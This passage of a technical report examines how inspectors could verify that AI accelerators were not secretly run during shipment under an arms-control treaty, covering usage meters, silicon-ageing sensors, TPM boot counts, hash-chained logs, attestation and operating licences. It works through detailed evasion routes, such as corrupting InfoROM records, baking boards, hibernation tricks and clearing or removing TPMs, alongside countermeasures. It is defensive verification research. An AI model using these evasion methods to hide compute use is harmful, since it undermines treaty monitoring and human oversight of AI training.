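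The closest thing to a usage meter that NVIDIA documents here is a query that returns a single number, the seconds the driver has been loaded (*nvmlBBXTimeData_v1_t Struct Reference*, 2026). An idle hour and an hour of training count the same, which is acceptable for proving dormancy. NVIDIA does not explicitly state that the number survives a power cut, but a cumulative count has to be stored somewhere, and the black box saves its contents to the InfoROM.

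Those saves are the first weakness. The library can report when the last save began and how long it took, but it returns an error if the black box has not saved anything yet. A driver can therefore be running before any save has happened, and a power cut at that point might hide the session. NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*, which documents the same query for Python users, gives no interval between saves. An inspector could measure the interval by repeatedly querying the time of the last save over a day or so.

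The second weakness is dependence on the driver, which runs on a host that the holder chooses. The DragonFly BSD operating-system project hosts a copy of NVIDIA driver source code that includes the command for querying the last save, so a holder can study at least part of this mechanism. A modified driver might skip the count if the driver keeps it, but skipping it would be considerably harder if signed firmware on the accelerator keeps it. It is unclear from NVIDIA's one-line description which of the two keeps the count.

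The memory may offer little protection against tampering. The library checks the InfoROM with checksums, short numbers computed from the contents. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but someone who knows how it is computed can change the contents and compute a new one. A signature would prevent this, but NVIDIA does not describe one for the driver time.

The chip may also keep working if the record is damaged. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* tells customers that the driver will not rely on a corrupted InfoROM and that its error records may be affected, but that they need do nothing if their services still run normally. That advice is sensible for a cloud customer, but a holder could corrupt the record on purpose and blame the flood. The agreement should therefore treat an unreadable record as a failed test, whatever the explanation.

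| Record | After a power cut | Protection | Can the holder change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy total | Lost | None needed, because it resets | Yes, by reloading the driver |
| Seconds with the driver loaded | Apparently kept, up to the last save | Checksum; no signature described | Probably, by rewriting the flash |
| Lifetime memory errors | Kept | Checksum; no signature described | Probably, by rewriting the flash |

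Memory errors are weak evidence. A new error between the two readings would suggest that somebody had used the chip, but errors are rare enough that a chip could run for days without one. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi also describes a command that resets error counts, with an option for the lifetime totals, though that option may not work on every generation of chip. The library can list memory pages that the chip has stopped using because of errors, with the time each was retired. A retirement dated during the journey would be hard to explain unless the chip had been used or the host's clock was wrong.

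The driver time would probably catch a careless holder, such as a company whose staff borrowed the chips for a weekend, but it is much too weak against a government. Closing the gap may take fairly little engineering work. The library can already fetch a signed attestation report from the GPU, and a firmware update could in principle add a usage total to that report. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept of his whole licensing scheme, which includes a meter, would take three months, and a more robust version six. He cautions that both figures could be wrong because the details of chip designs are not public.

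### Several meters on one chip

Petrie, following earlier work by Kulp and co-authors, suggests fitting redundant meters and checking that their readings agree. A holder then has to falsify all of them by matching amounts. Six days of full work on an H100 would add 518,400 seconds, about 9.3 × 10¹⁴ clock cycles and about 100 kilowatt-hours to the readings. If the holder blocked only the cycle counter, the meters would show 100 kilowatt-hours of added consumption but no added cycles. If the holder slowed the time source tenfold, the readings would imply a speed of 18 billion cycles per second, far beyond what the chip can do.

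Consistency checks can only be as tight as the chip's normal operating range allows. If an H100 can draw anything from 70 to 700 watts, a holder could reduce the energy reading by a factor of ten and the chip would look as if it had been idling. The checks must also allow for ordinary sensor error to avoid false alarms. They therefore work better between seconds and cycles, whose ratio varies within a fairly narrow range, than between either of these and energy.

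Comparisons between meters also fail if the meters share a weakness. Three totals in the same flash component still agree after a holder restores an old copy of the component's entire contents. Two counters driven by the same clock slow down together. A designer would do better to put one total in eFuses and another in flash, and to take the time from a source other than the arithmetic clock. Having different firmware maintain each total would also help, though it adds cost and more code to inspect.

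The chip also needs to respond to a failed check. Petrie proposes that it discard the remaining allowance on its current licence. A meter meant to prove dormancy could instead burn a fuse, so that inspectors can still see there was a mismatch even if the holder has since made the totals agree again.

### Starting the meter before anything else

A counter that starts when the driver loads misses anything that ran before the driver or without it. The counter must therefore start before the chip can run any code the holder supplies.

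This requires the chip to start up in a fixed order. The root of trust first checks the signature on the firmware. The firmware then loads the stored total, records the new power-up and starts the counter before it releases the clock to the arithmetic units. If it cannot read the stored total or write the new one, it should leave the clock off. This rule is harsher than the one cloud customers face today, and it would leave some honest owners with chips that need repair.

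Petrie's scheme uses a similar order, with licence checks beginning once the chip has verified its firmware. He notes that NVIDIA's product brief for a version of the H100 describes a separate security device that authenticates the firmware before the GPU can start from it, so existing hardware may already support firmware verification. The meter must also keep running after the chip starts. Petrie worries that an owner could find a way to use the chip without triggering the usage checks, and he recommends tying them to operations that happen often and are hard to disable. The arithmetic clock is a good candidate, because the chip cannot do useful work without it.

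## Wear in the silicon as a sign of use

Transistor wear is harder to erase than a stored count, but it is small, and another week of use adds very little wear to a chip that has already run for years.

### How use slows a circuit

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Ageing raises that threshold, so the transistor switches more slowly. One main cause is bias temperature instability (BTI). While the gate has a voltage on it, charge gets trapped in or near the thin layer of insulation beneath it, and heat speeds this up. BTI requires only voltage, so a chip that is powered but idle ages too. Some of the charge escapes once the voltage is removed. The other main cause is hot-carrier injection. When current flows through a transistor, a few electrons gain enough energy to lodge in the insulation at one end, and most of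 that damage is permanent.

A ring oscillator makes the slowdown measurable. It is a loop with an odd number of inverters, circuits that each output the opposite of their input, so the loop never settles and a signal keeps going round. If the inverters have delays d₁ to d_k, one full oscillation takes

T = 2 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k).

*An In-Depth Study of Ring Oscillator Reliability under Accelerated Degradation and Annealing* (Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, 2024) tested rings of 51 inverters that oscillate about 1.8 billion times a second. If ageing adds 1% to every delay, such a ring loses about 18 million oscillations a second, which a simple counter can detect.

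The slowdown S after a time t under stress usually follows a power law,

S ≈ A × tⁿ,

where A depends on voltage and temperature, and n is well below 1. The closest evidence here for a modern accelerator is from Sobas and Marc (2023), in *Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA*. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture, which let them put 5,103 ring oscillators on nine commercial chips. They kept the chips under stress for 8,000 hours, or about eleven months, at temperatures from 25 to 115 °C and at up to 1.3 times the normal voltage. No oscillator slowed by more than about 1%. At 25 °C and normal voltage the slowdown was about 0.2%. The fitted value of n was 0.24, and a similar study of an older 28-nanometre chip had found 0.265.

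With n = 0.24, the first hour of use causes 29% of the slowdown that a whole week would cause.

### Odometers and recycled chips

*Silicon odometer* (2007) introduced a sensitive way to measure such small changes. It compares two ring oscillators on the same chip, one stressed and one kept fresh, by counting how many cycles the faster one takes to gain a full cycle on the slower. The count is 100 if the stressed ring is 1% slower, and falls to 91 if it becomes 1.1% slower. On a 130-nanometre test chip, the method resolved delays 50 times more finely than earlier techniques. In *An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB* (2010), Keane, Wang and colleagues separated the effects of BTI, hot carriers and insulation breakdown.

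Most sensors since then have been built for buyers who want to know whether a chip has ever run, because some dealers take used chips off discarded boards and sell them as new. *Performance Optimization for On-Chip Sensors to Detect Recycled ICs* (Shakya, Guin and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual design, which compares two oscillators. The reference oscillator normally has its power cut off, while the stressed one ages whenever the chip is on. A chip counts as used if the difference between their frequencies exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects fewer new chips but lets more used ones through.

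The first such sensor, from 2012, needed at least a month of use. According to Shakya and colleagues, the sensors in *Low-cost on-chip structures for combating die and IC recycling* (Guin, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) needed only three days. Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues add in *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current* that the three-day figure held only for a chip in constant use, and that the sensor still could not always distinguish new chips from used ones.

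Other methods need no added sensor. Each cell of a chip's working memory tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and ageing changes which value some cells settle at. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) used this effect to test off-the-shelf microcontrollers, and reported that the test misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 new chips and fewer than one in 10,000 chips aged for nine days. *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (2022) compared neighbouring oscillators on 35 commercial FPGAs and distinguished fresh chips from aged ones, except where the ageing had been very short.

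Claims about detecting shorter periods of use need more caution. The patent *Aging-sensitive recycling sensors for chip authentication* claims that a sensor with boosted voltage can detect a tenth of a second of use with negligible error, but Shakya and colleagues write that this kind of sensor takes up a lot of space and depends heavily on its initial calibration. Simulations can also greatly overstate wear. Alnuayri and colleagues simulated a 22-nanometre ring that slows by about 17% in a year at 25 °C, roughly eighty times the slowdown Sobas and Marc measured over eleven months at the same temperature. The circuits and processes differ, but a verifier should not set a threshold from a simulation.

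Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014), in *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, tested an oscillator sensor on 90-nanometre chips. They also proposed a sensor that counts clock cycles or switching activity and writes the total into antifuses, which are links that start open and conduct permanently once programmed. This second sensor can identify very short use because it is a digital counter, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as other digital counters.

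### One more week on an old chip

Inspectors can measure the same chip before and after the journey, which gives them an advantage over someone buying a suspect chip. The buyer has to compare that chip with others, and manufacturing differences can easily hide the wear. Sobas and Marc found that identical oscillators on different chips varied by up to nearly 10% before any ageing, ten times the largest slowdown they later measured.

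However, recycled-chip sensors only have to distinguish new from used, and the accelerators in the flood shipment are already used. Suppose a sensor has been under stress for two years, or 104 weeks. With n = 0.24, another week increases its accumulated slowdown by only

(105/104)^0.24 − 1 ≈ 0.23%.

A sensor that first receives power at departure, and runs for that same week, shows

(1/104)^0.24 ≈ 33%

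of the slowdown it would reach in two years. With n = 0.2, the two figures would be 0.19% and 39%.

The table converts this into actual slowdown by scaling the FPGA results for 8,000 hours. The "mild" figures use the 0.2% found at 25 °C and normal voltage, and the "harsh" figures use the 1% maximum.

| Secret use | Fresh sensor, mild | Fresh sensor, harsh | Two-year-old sensor, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
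| 1 hour | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.00002% |
| 7 hours | 0.04% | 0.18% | 0.0001% |
| 1 day | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.0004% |
| 1 week | 0.08% | 0.40% | 0.003% |

Sobas and Marc could measure changes in delay to within 0.009%, which they call the best accuracy achieved on an FPGA. Even that accuracy would be too low to detect the extra week on a two-year-old sensor. On a fresh sensor, the same week would change the delay by about nine times the measurement error under mild conditions and over forty times under harsh ones. The figures for short periods assume that the power law holds far below 8,000 hours. This is plausible because Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues found that it held on their 28-nanometre chips for stress times between 60 milliseconds and 3,000 seconds, though n may differ on another process.

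### A fresh sensor for each journey

The designer could therefore put a few dozen ring oscillators on the chip and leave them disconnected from the power supply. At departure, the inspectors would briefly switch on the next unused oscillator and record its frequency. The chip would then burn a fuse that permanently connects this oscillator to the supply of the arithmetic units. At arrival, the inspectors would measure its frequency again. The oscillator could then age normally, because the next journey would use a different one.

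This needs little new technology. Shakya and colleagues already propose burning fuses to select the best of several oscillator pairs on a chip. The monitors would also take up little space. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues fitted more than 600, with their test circuits, into one square millimetre, and the H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres.

The unused oscillators would also serve as references. An oscillator's frequency changes with temperature and supply voltage, and Sobas and Marc had to hold the temperature of their chips to within 0.05 °C. Inspectors in a warehouse could not do that, but comparing the sensor with its neighbours removes most of this effect, because they are all at nearly the same temperature and voltage. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues warn that an attacker can defeat a sensor with a single reference by ageing the reference too, which removes the difference between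 them. With dozens of references, the holder would have to age all of them by the same amount, and even then the inspectors could compare the readings with those taken at departure.

A fresh sensor is much better at showing that a chip ran than at showing for how long. Doubling the time under stress increases the slowdown by only 18%, so a 10% error in the slowdown becomes an error of nearly 50% in the estimated time. A technician's five-minute check for water damage would cause about a third as much slowdown as seven hours of operation. The method therefore suits the no-power rule. Inspectors must take the arrival reading within seconds of switching the chip on, or wear from the inspection itself will use up much of the margin.

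### False alarms across a shipment

If 0.009% is the typical random error of one reading, the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.013%. To limit false alarms to one chip in a thousand, the threshold would have to be about 0.04%. A week of use under mild conditions would nearly always produce a difference above this threshold, but seven hours would do so only about half the time.

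Averaging across chips helps if the holder runs the whole shipment. *Detection of fraudulently recycled integrated circuits* calculates, from simulations of a 65-nanometre process, that a random sample of 130 chips is enough to identify a recycled batch at a significance level of 0.01. Sampling works less well if the holder runs only a few chips. If 30 of the 3,000 had run, a sample of 130 would include none of them about a quarter of the time. The inspectors should therefore measure every chip, which is feasible because each already has to start up for its other tests.

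### Fading and baking

Part of the wear disappears by itself. *Compact Degradation Sensors for Monitoring NBTI and Oxide Degradation* (2018) explains that recovery starts as soon as the stress ends, because some of the trapped charge leaves the insulation. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues found that lightly stressed ordinary oscillators could recover more than 45% of their slowdown at room temperature, in tests lasting up to 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). After a week of stress, the permanent share is probably larger. But if the 0.08% slowdown in the mild case fell by half before the crates arrived, it would be at the threshold. Storage makes this worse, because a holder could run the chips in January and let them recover until an inspection in December.

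Heat speeds up recovery. The lightly stressed oscillators recovered completely above 150 °C. Common lead-free solders melt at about 217 °C, so a holder could in principle bake whole boards after using them, although the accelerator's memory might not survive it.

A sensor that ages mainly through hot carriers would be harder to reset. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues built one that slowed by about 0.2% in 50 minutes at normal voltage, far more than the table's prediction for an ordinary oscillator. After heavy stress at 2.4 volts, it barely recovered at room temperature, and even 325 °C reversed only about 30% of the damage. But enough heat could remove nearly all of the damage when it was light, as it would be in a fresh sensor after a short journey.

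The proposed defence against baking is to add oscillators that the factory has worn out on purpose. These stay disconnected from the power supply and speed up slightly as their damage heals. Baking a board would make the journey sensor look new, but it would also heal the worn oscillators more than an ordinary journey could. The worn oscillators might also help to detect use directly, because they would heal faster on a chip that ran hot for a week than on one in a cool crate. Heat in a truck parked in the desert could have a similar effect, so the shipment would need a temperature record that the verifier trusts.

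### Keeping the stress off the sensor

A holder would do better to prevent the wear. In the design Shakya and colleagues describe, a control signal cuts the power to both oscillators during manufacturing and testing, so new chips leave the factory unworn. A holder who could send that signal during the journey could run the chip without ageing the sensor. The connection made at departure must therefore override every sleep and factory mode. The holder would then have to cut or bypass wires inside the chip, which is much harder.

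The holder could also run the chip cooler and at a lower voltage. Because of the power law, conditions that halve the slowdown from wear make a week of use look like about nine hours. The chip would compute more slowly, but the holder would probably accept that if the reading stayed below the threshold.

The measurement can also be faked if the chip's own firmware reports the frequency, because a holder who controls the firmware can make it repeat the departure value regardless of any wear since. The sensor in *Detection of fraudulently recycled integrated circuits* avoids this by producing a steady voltage on one of the chip's existing pins, which inspectors can measure with their own ordinary test equipment. On an accelerator, the board would have to make such a pin accessible.

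### Accelerators already in use

The experiments described here used test chips, microcontrollers and FPGAs, not data-centre accelerators. The newest process among them was 16 nanometres, several generations older than the H100's, so the same slowdown and the same n may not apply to the H100. Chip makers test how their products age, and NVIDIA may well have the relevant measurements. An independent test would be fairly simple on a chip with accessible oscillators. Researchers could run some accelerators for a week, leave others in their crates, and ask inspectors who don't know which were run to sort them.

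Alnuayri and colleagues note that modern chips already contain ring oscillators for checking the manufacturing process. If these receive power whenever the chip runs, they have aged with it, so a week of secret use would hardly change them. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports that its authors knew of no systems with hardware for detecting ageing. Sensors with no prior wear would therefore probably require new chip designs, since a firmware update cannot add an unused oscillator to an H100 that lacks one.

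## Signed boot records and remote attestation

Accelerators already in use may have no unworn sensors, but they and their host servers can often sign a record of the software that started them. This record describes only the latest start-up, so it needs additions to cover a journey.

### How measured boot works

Measured boot records each piece of software that runs while a computer starts. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, usually 256 bits long. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

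On a server, the process has four steps.

1. The power comes on and a protected register starts at zero. The processor runs a small piece of code that the owner cannot easily change.
2. This code computes the hash of the server's firmware, adds it to the register, and only then lets the firmware run.
3. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system.
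4. When a verifier sends a nonce, a security chip signs the nonce together with the contents of the register.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only supply a hash m, which the security chip combines with the current value R:

R′ = H(R ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. If the firmware, bootloader and operating system have the hashes f, b and k, the register ends up holding

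H(H(H(0 ‖ f) ‖ b) ‖ k).

A modified bootloader would change b and therefore the final value. It cannot hide the modification, because the firmware adds the bootloader's hash to the register before running it. The server also keeps an ordinary list of the hashes. The verifier recalculates the final value from this list, compares it with the signed one, and checks that every hash on the list belongs to approved software.

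### Why a clean boot is weak evidence

The register resets to zero at each power-up. Suppose the holder starts a server with its own software on Tuesday, trains a model for two days and switches the server off. On Friday, inspectors start it with the approved software. The calculation begins from zero and produces the same value as it would if the server had been off all week until then. The nonce does not help, since it only shows that the signature dates from Friday.

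A correct boot record is still useful because it shows that approved firmware is taking the arrival reading, and a usage meter is only as reliable as the firmware that maintains it. But the holder could have installed other firmware during the journey and restored the approved version afterwards, so the verifier also needs evidence that persists from one boot to the next.

### The clock and counts in a TPM

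Most servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or an equivalent circuit inside another chip. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, defines the current version, TPM 2.0, in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). The TPM holds the measured-boot registers and the keys that sign them. It also keeps a clock, two counts and a flag, described in *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the Arch Linux manual page for a program that reads them.

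| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Time | Milliseconds since the TPM last powered on |
| Clock | Total milliseconds with the power on since somebody last cleared the TPM |
| Reset count | Number of full resets since somebody last cleared the TPM |
| Restart count | Roughly, the number of times the TPM has resumed from a saved state, as after hibernation, since the last full reset |
| Safe | Whether the TPM can rule out having reported a higher Clock value before |

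The program reads these values without a signature, so a verifier who distrusts the holder cannot rely on its output. The command TPM2_GetTime returns the same structure signed, according to the programming reference *Class TPMS_TIME_INFO*. The signed report on the boot registers also includes the Clock value, both counts and the flag.

The TPM saves Clock to non-volatile memory only at intervals, to limit wear. The interval is a power of two in code that TCG (2014) published with an earlier edition of the specification. For example, 2²² milliseconds would be about 70 minutes. If the power fails between saves, Clock resumes from an older value, and the TPM sets the safe flag to "no" when it next starts, as a copy of the TPM code hosted by Android shows.

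The reset count does not have this weakness, because the TPM updates it during start-up. The count rises by one whether the run lasts ten seconds or ten days.

### Comparing departure with arrival

Suppose a server shuts down normally two minutes after the departure report and takes four minutes to start and answer at arrival. The table compares an honest journey with two secret runs, assuming the TPM saves Clock every 70 minutes.

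| Value | Departure | Arrival, no secret use | Arrival after a 40-minute run | Arrival after a six-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (seconds) | 38,000,500 | 38,000,860 | 38,000,860 | 38,519,260 |
| Reset count | 212 | 213 | 214 | 214 |
| Safe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In the 40-minute run, the holder cut the power before Clock's next save, so Clock recorded none of the run. The reset count still rose by two, once for the secret run and once for the inspection. The six-day run also added only one extra reset, but Clock recorded how long the server was on. If the holder tried to keep Clock's value low by cutting the power every 70 minutes for six days, with five minutes between sessions, the reset count would rise by about 115.

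The Time value in the arrival report should match the four minutes the inspectors timed on their own watch. If it shows three hours, the server was already running when they thought they were switching it on.

Some restarts have legitimate causes, since servers may restart themselves after a firmware update or when they detect new hardware. But if the verifier tolerates one unexplained reset, the holder can use it to hide a run of nearly 70 minutes. With five minutes lost to loading, one such run on all 3,000 H100s in the flood shipment would yield about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so two would almost reach the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²². Inspectors could find out beforehand how many times a given server model restarts after a move, and allow exactly that number. A TPM maker could also shorten the saving interval to 2¹⁶ milliseconds (66 seconds), so that an extra reset would hide a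 run of only about a minute.

Hibernation could also hide a secret run. When a server hibernates, its TPM saves its state, and the next start raises the restart count instead of the reset count. The next full reset sets the restart count back to zero. A holder could therefore put the server into hibernation at departure, wake it for one secret run, cut the power, and deliver it. The inspectors' start would be a full reset, so they would find a reset count of 213 and a restart count of zero, as if nothing had happened. The safe flag would read "no", but an honest holder could have the same flag after a power failure.

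The simplest remedy is for inspectors to cut the power themselves at departure, without an orderly shutdown. The next start then has to be a full reset, so any secret run adds to the reset count and the count is no longer ambiguous. The drawbacks are that the safe flag will read "no" whether or not the chip was run, so it stops being useful, and that Clock may lose up to 70 minutes.

### Clearing or bypassing the TPM

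The TPM2_Clear command, which prepares the TPM for a new owner, resets both Clock and the reset count to zero. A holder could clear the TPM, run the server for six days, and then restart it repeatedly until the reset count was back at 212. At three minutes per restart this would take about eleven hours, and a script could do it on all 375 servers at once. The holder could also restore Clock after clearing it, because the code from TCG lets an owner set Clock forward to any value, though never backward.

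The verifier can prevent this by requiring a signing key that belongs to the TPM's current owner, because TPM2_Clear destroys such keys. If the inspectors have the TPM create one at departure, a cleared TPM cannot use it to sign the arrival report, and the agreement can treat a missing key as a failed test. For privacy, the TPM adds a secret number to the counts in reports signed with this type of key. The number stays the same for a given key, so the difference between the counts in two reports is still correct. A key derived from the manufacturer's permanent secret would be a worse choice, because the holder could regenerate it after clearing the TPM.

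Preventing the holder from running the server without the TPM is harder. The TPM code that Android hosts updates the counts when the TPM receives a start-up command from the server, but modified firmware could start the server without sending that command. On some server boards the TPM is a small plug-in module, so the holder might only have to remove it and put it back before the inspection. In both cases the reset count would be 213 at arrival, no matter how much the server had run in transit.

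A server can run without its TPM, but a usage meter inside the accelerator can keep the arithmetic clock off until the meter has started.

### Hash-chained logs

Counts alone cannot distinguish a customs check from an hour of training. A log could add the firmware version, the start time and the length of each session, but the log needs protection against editing. The standard way to provide it is a hash chain, which uses the same operation as measured boot. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, the device computes

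Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

and stores the latest L in protected memory that keeps its contents without power. TPM 2.0 already has a suitable kind of storage, an area that software can extend in this way but cannot overwrite.

Suppose the log has 212 entries at departure and the verifier keeps a signed copy of L₂₁₂. If the holder does not run the chip on the way, the log gains one entry, for the inspectors' boot, and the verifier can calculate L₂₁₃ from it. If the holder does run the chip, entry 213 records that run and entry 214 records the inspection. The holder could delete entry 213, or change the run's recorded duration from six days to five minutes, but then the verifier's calculation would not match the value the device signs.

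Only the latest L needs protected memory. The entries can be stored on an ordinary disk. If each entry is 64 bytes, a device that started once a day for ten years would accumulate about 234 kilobytes.

The log also helps an honest holder. If a customs officer asked for a demonstration, the log would show one short session with approved firmware, and the verifier could compare it with the holder's declaration and the officer's paperwork.

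A hash chain protects existing log entries but cannot reveal a session that was never logged. Like a usage meter, the log therefore has to start before any workload can, and the firmware has to update it regularly in case of a power cut. The chain does not stop a holder from restoring an old copy of the log with the matching old value of L, so the log also needs a monotonic counter.

### Accelerators in borrowed servers

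All the TPM evidence concerns the host. If the holder moved the accelerator boards into other machines and trained a model on them for six days, the TPMs in the original servers would still accurately report one new reset each at arrival.

The accelerator therefore needs its own boot count, clock and log, controlled by its own root of trust. Comparing these records with those in the host's TPM would then be a good test. If eight accelerators have each started twenty times since departure and their host has started once, somebody ran them in another machine. The accelerator's log could also record the host's identity at each boot, which would help honest owners explain maintenance work, although a borrowed host could supply a false identity.

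### What an NVIDIA accelerator can sign today

NVIDIA's newer accelerators already support a version of measured boot. According to NVIDIA's description of its fleet-monitoring service, software on the host collects measurements from the GPU while it is running, and the GPU signs them using certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root of trust. The host sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with expected values that NVIDIA generates when it builds each firmware version, then returns a pass or a fail.

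Passing NVIDIA's remote attestation shows that a GPU is genuine and has an approved configuration, which helps a verifier rule out dummies and modified firmware at arrival. However, NVIDIA's description of the process does not mention a boot count, a counter of powered-on time or a log of earlier sessions.

| Evidence | TPM 2.0 in the host | NVIDIA's GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Software or configuration now | Yes | Yes |
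| Number of earlier boots | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Total powered time | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Moves with the accelerator | No | Yes |

The signed measurements might include a boot count that NVIDIA's general overview doesn't mention. A laboratory could look for one by collecting a report, restarting the GPU ten times and collecting another. Any number that had gone up by ten might be the boot count. If there is none, NVIDIA would mainly have to add a protected counter and include it in the report, since the GPU can already sign measurements.

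The signature also depends on a key inside the chip, which someone with physical access might extract. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. Fingerprints could show that the same chip left and arrived, but not whether it was operated on the way.

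### Pinging a chip that is switched off

Location checks use attestation over a network. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how such a reply rules out that the chip is beyond a certain distance. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the distance d cannot be more than

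d = v × t / 2.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds, there and back, must be within 200 kilometres. The holder can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without moving the signing key out of the chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls delay-based schemes the most promising approach to verifying a chip's location.

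The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of locating a chip by pinging it at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. Pinging therefore cannot reliably distinguish a declared warehouse from a data centre a few streets away.

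It also stops working when the chips are off. A verifier might hope that ten days without a reply would at least suggest ten days without use. But a chip in a crate never replies, and neither does a chip that is training a model in a building with no outside connection. Training needs links between the chips, but it does not need the internet. Silence is therefore about equally likely in both cases:

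P(silence | dormant) ≈ P(silence | secretly running) ≈ 1.

By Bayes' rule, silence from a chip is not evidence of whether it was operated if silence is equally likely in both cases. A verifier who thought there was a 10% chance of cheating before the journey should still think so after ten days without contact. Silence would be informative only if the chip had to stop working when it lost contact, which requires an operating licence.

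Pinging can still shorten the period in doubt. If the chips reply until an hour before loading and again within an hour of unloading, the holder cannot secretly stretch a two-day drive into a ten-day gap. For long storage, the two sides could keep a small part of each chip powered, with the arithmetic clock off. That part would answer a challenge every hour with a signed meter reading, so the verifier would receive 8,760 readings per chip each year instead of one. The warehouse would need power and a network connection, and the two sides would have to give up the rule that nobody may switch the chips on. I think this could be worthwhile for chips stored for years, provided that the meter can be trusted.

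A separate tracker with its own battery can report while the chips are off. An I-Connect007 article describes trackers in Dell and Super Micro shipments containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Supply-chain sources said some trackers were about the size of a smartphone, and that they were commonly hidden in the packaging, though in one 2024 case they were inside the servers. Under a treaty, the two sides could use trackers openly. A tracker might reveal a long stop beside a powered building, but it only locates the crate, so a holder could remove the accelerators and let the crate continue.

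Physical inspections help less with dormancy than with smuggling. According to a summary on CSET's *export controls* page, the most effective approach to location checks would likely combine pinging with a small number of inspections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks, also points to periodic on-site audits for data centres without outside connections. An inspector who comes a month later can find smuggled chips missing because they usually stay away, but a holder who takes out its own chips and uses them for six days will have put them back by then.

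### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, a GPU-monitoring service that uses the attestation above, is the largest system of this kind that NVIDIA describes. NVIDIA first presented it as an opt-in service that customers would install to monitor their GPUs' usage, configuration and errors. TRT World reported before the release that the software would also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by NVIDIA. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service has been generally available since May 2026.

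On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control programme that will require neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department, and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but Voltgrid News points out that nobody outside the company has checked that number and that the announcement gives no start date or list of chip models. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures.

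Fleet Intelligence depends on an agent, a program on the host server that reads data such as power use, temperature, utilisation and errors from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. A verifier with access to this data would have a detailed history of each chip up to its departure, and could compare it with the chip's own counters. But the agent stops when the host does, and a host borrowed to run the chip during the journey would not have one. Fleet Intelligence would therefore have no data for the journey. Like an unanswered ping, this would not show whether the chip was off or running on another host.

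Fleet Intelligence's integrity checks run daily or on demand. Daily checks would be too infrequent to protect a short transfer, because 3,000 Rubins doing 8-bit work could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, more than the draft treaty allows for any training run. On-demand checks are more useful, since inspectors could run one as soon as the chips arrived. They would not work for the H100s in the flood shipment, because NVIDIA states that Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

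A rival state may also refuse to rely on a pass-or-fail result from a service that NVIDIA runs. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company over whether location features could act as backdoors, which NVIDIA denies. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so Chinese engineers could at least check what it collects. Their inspectors could also verify the GPU's signatures on their own computers, but they would still need NVIDIA's certificates and its list of expected measurements.

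## Operating licences that lapse before the journey

Meters, wear sensors and boot logs record what a chip did, but the verifier has to read them after the holder has had the chip alone for days. If the chip's operating licence lapses before it leaves the first site, inspectors only have to establish that nobody bypassed the lock that stops an unlicensed chip from running. A lack of signals from the chip then becomes informative, because without a new licence the chip either stayed dormant or ran because someone had bypassed the lock.

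The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a version of the idea in January 2024. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) reports its suggestion that a government or an international regulator could issue licences and renew them periodically, and that refusing a renewal would cut off access to AI training. CNAS meant the scheme to counter chip smuggling and dangerous training runs, but it also suits chips in transit.

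### What the chip checks

In Petrie's firmware design, a licence is a file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number, and an allowance in clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The manufacturer signs the chip's firmware, which contains the matching public key, so the holder cannot substitute another key without invalidating the manufacturer's signature.

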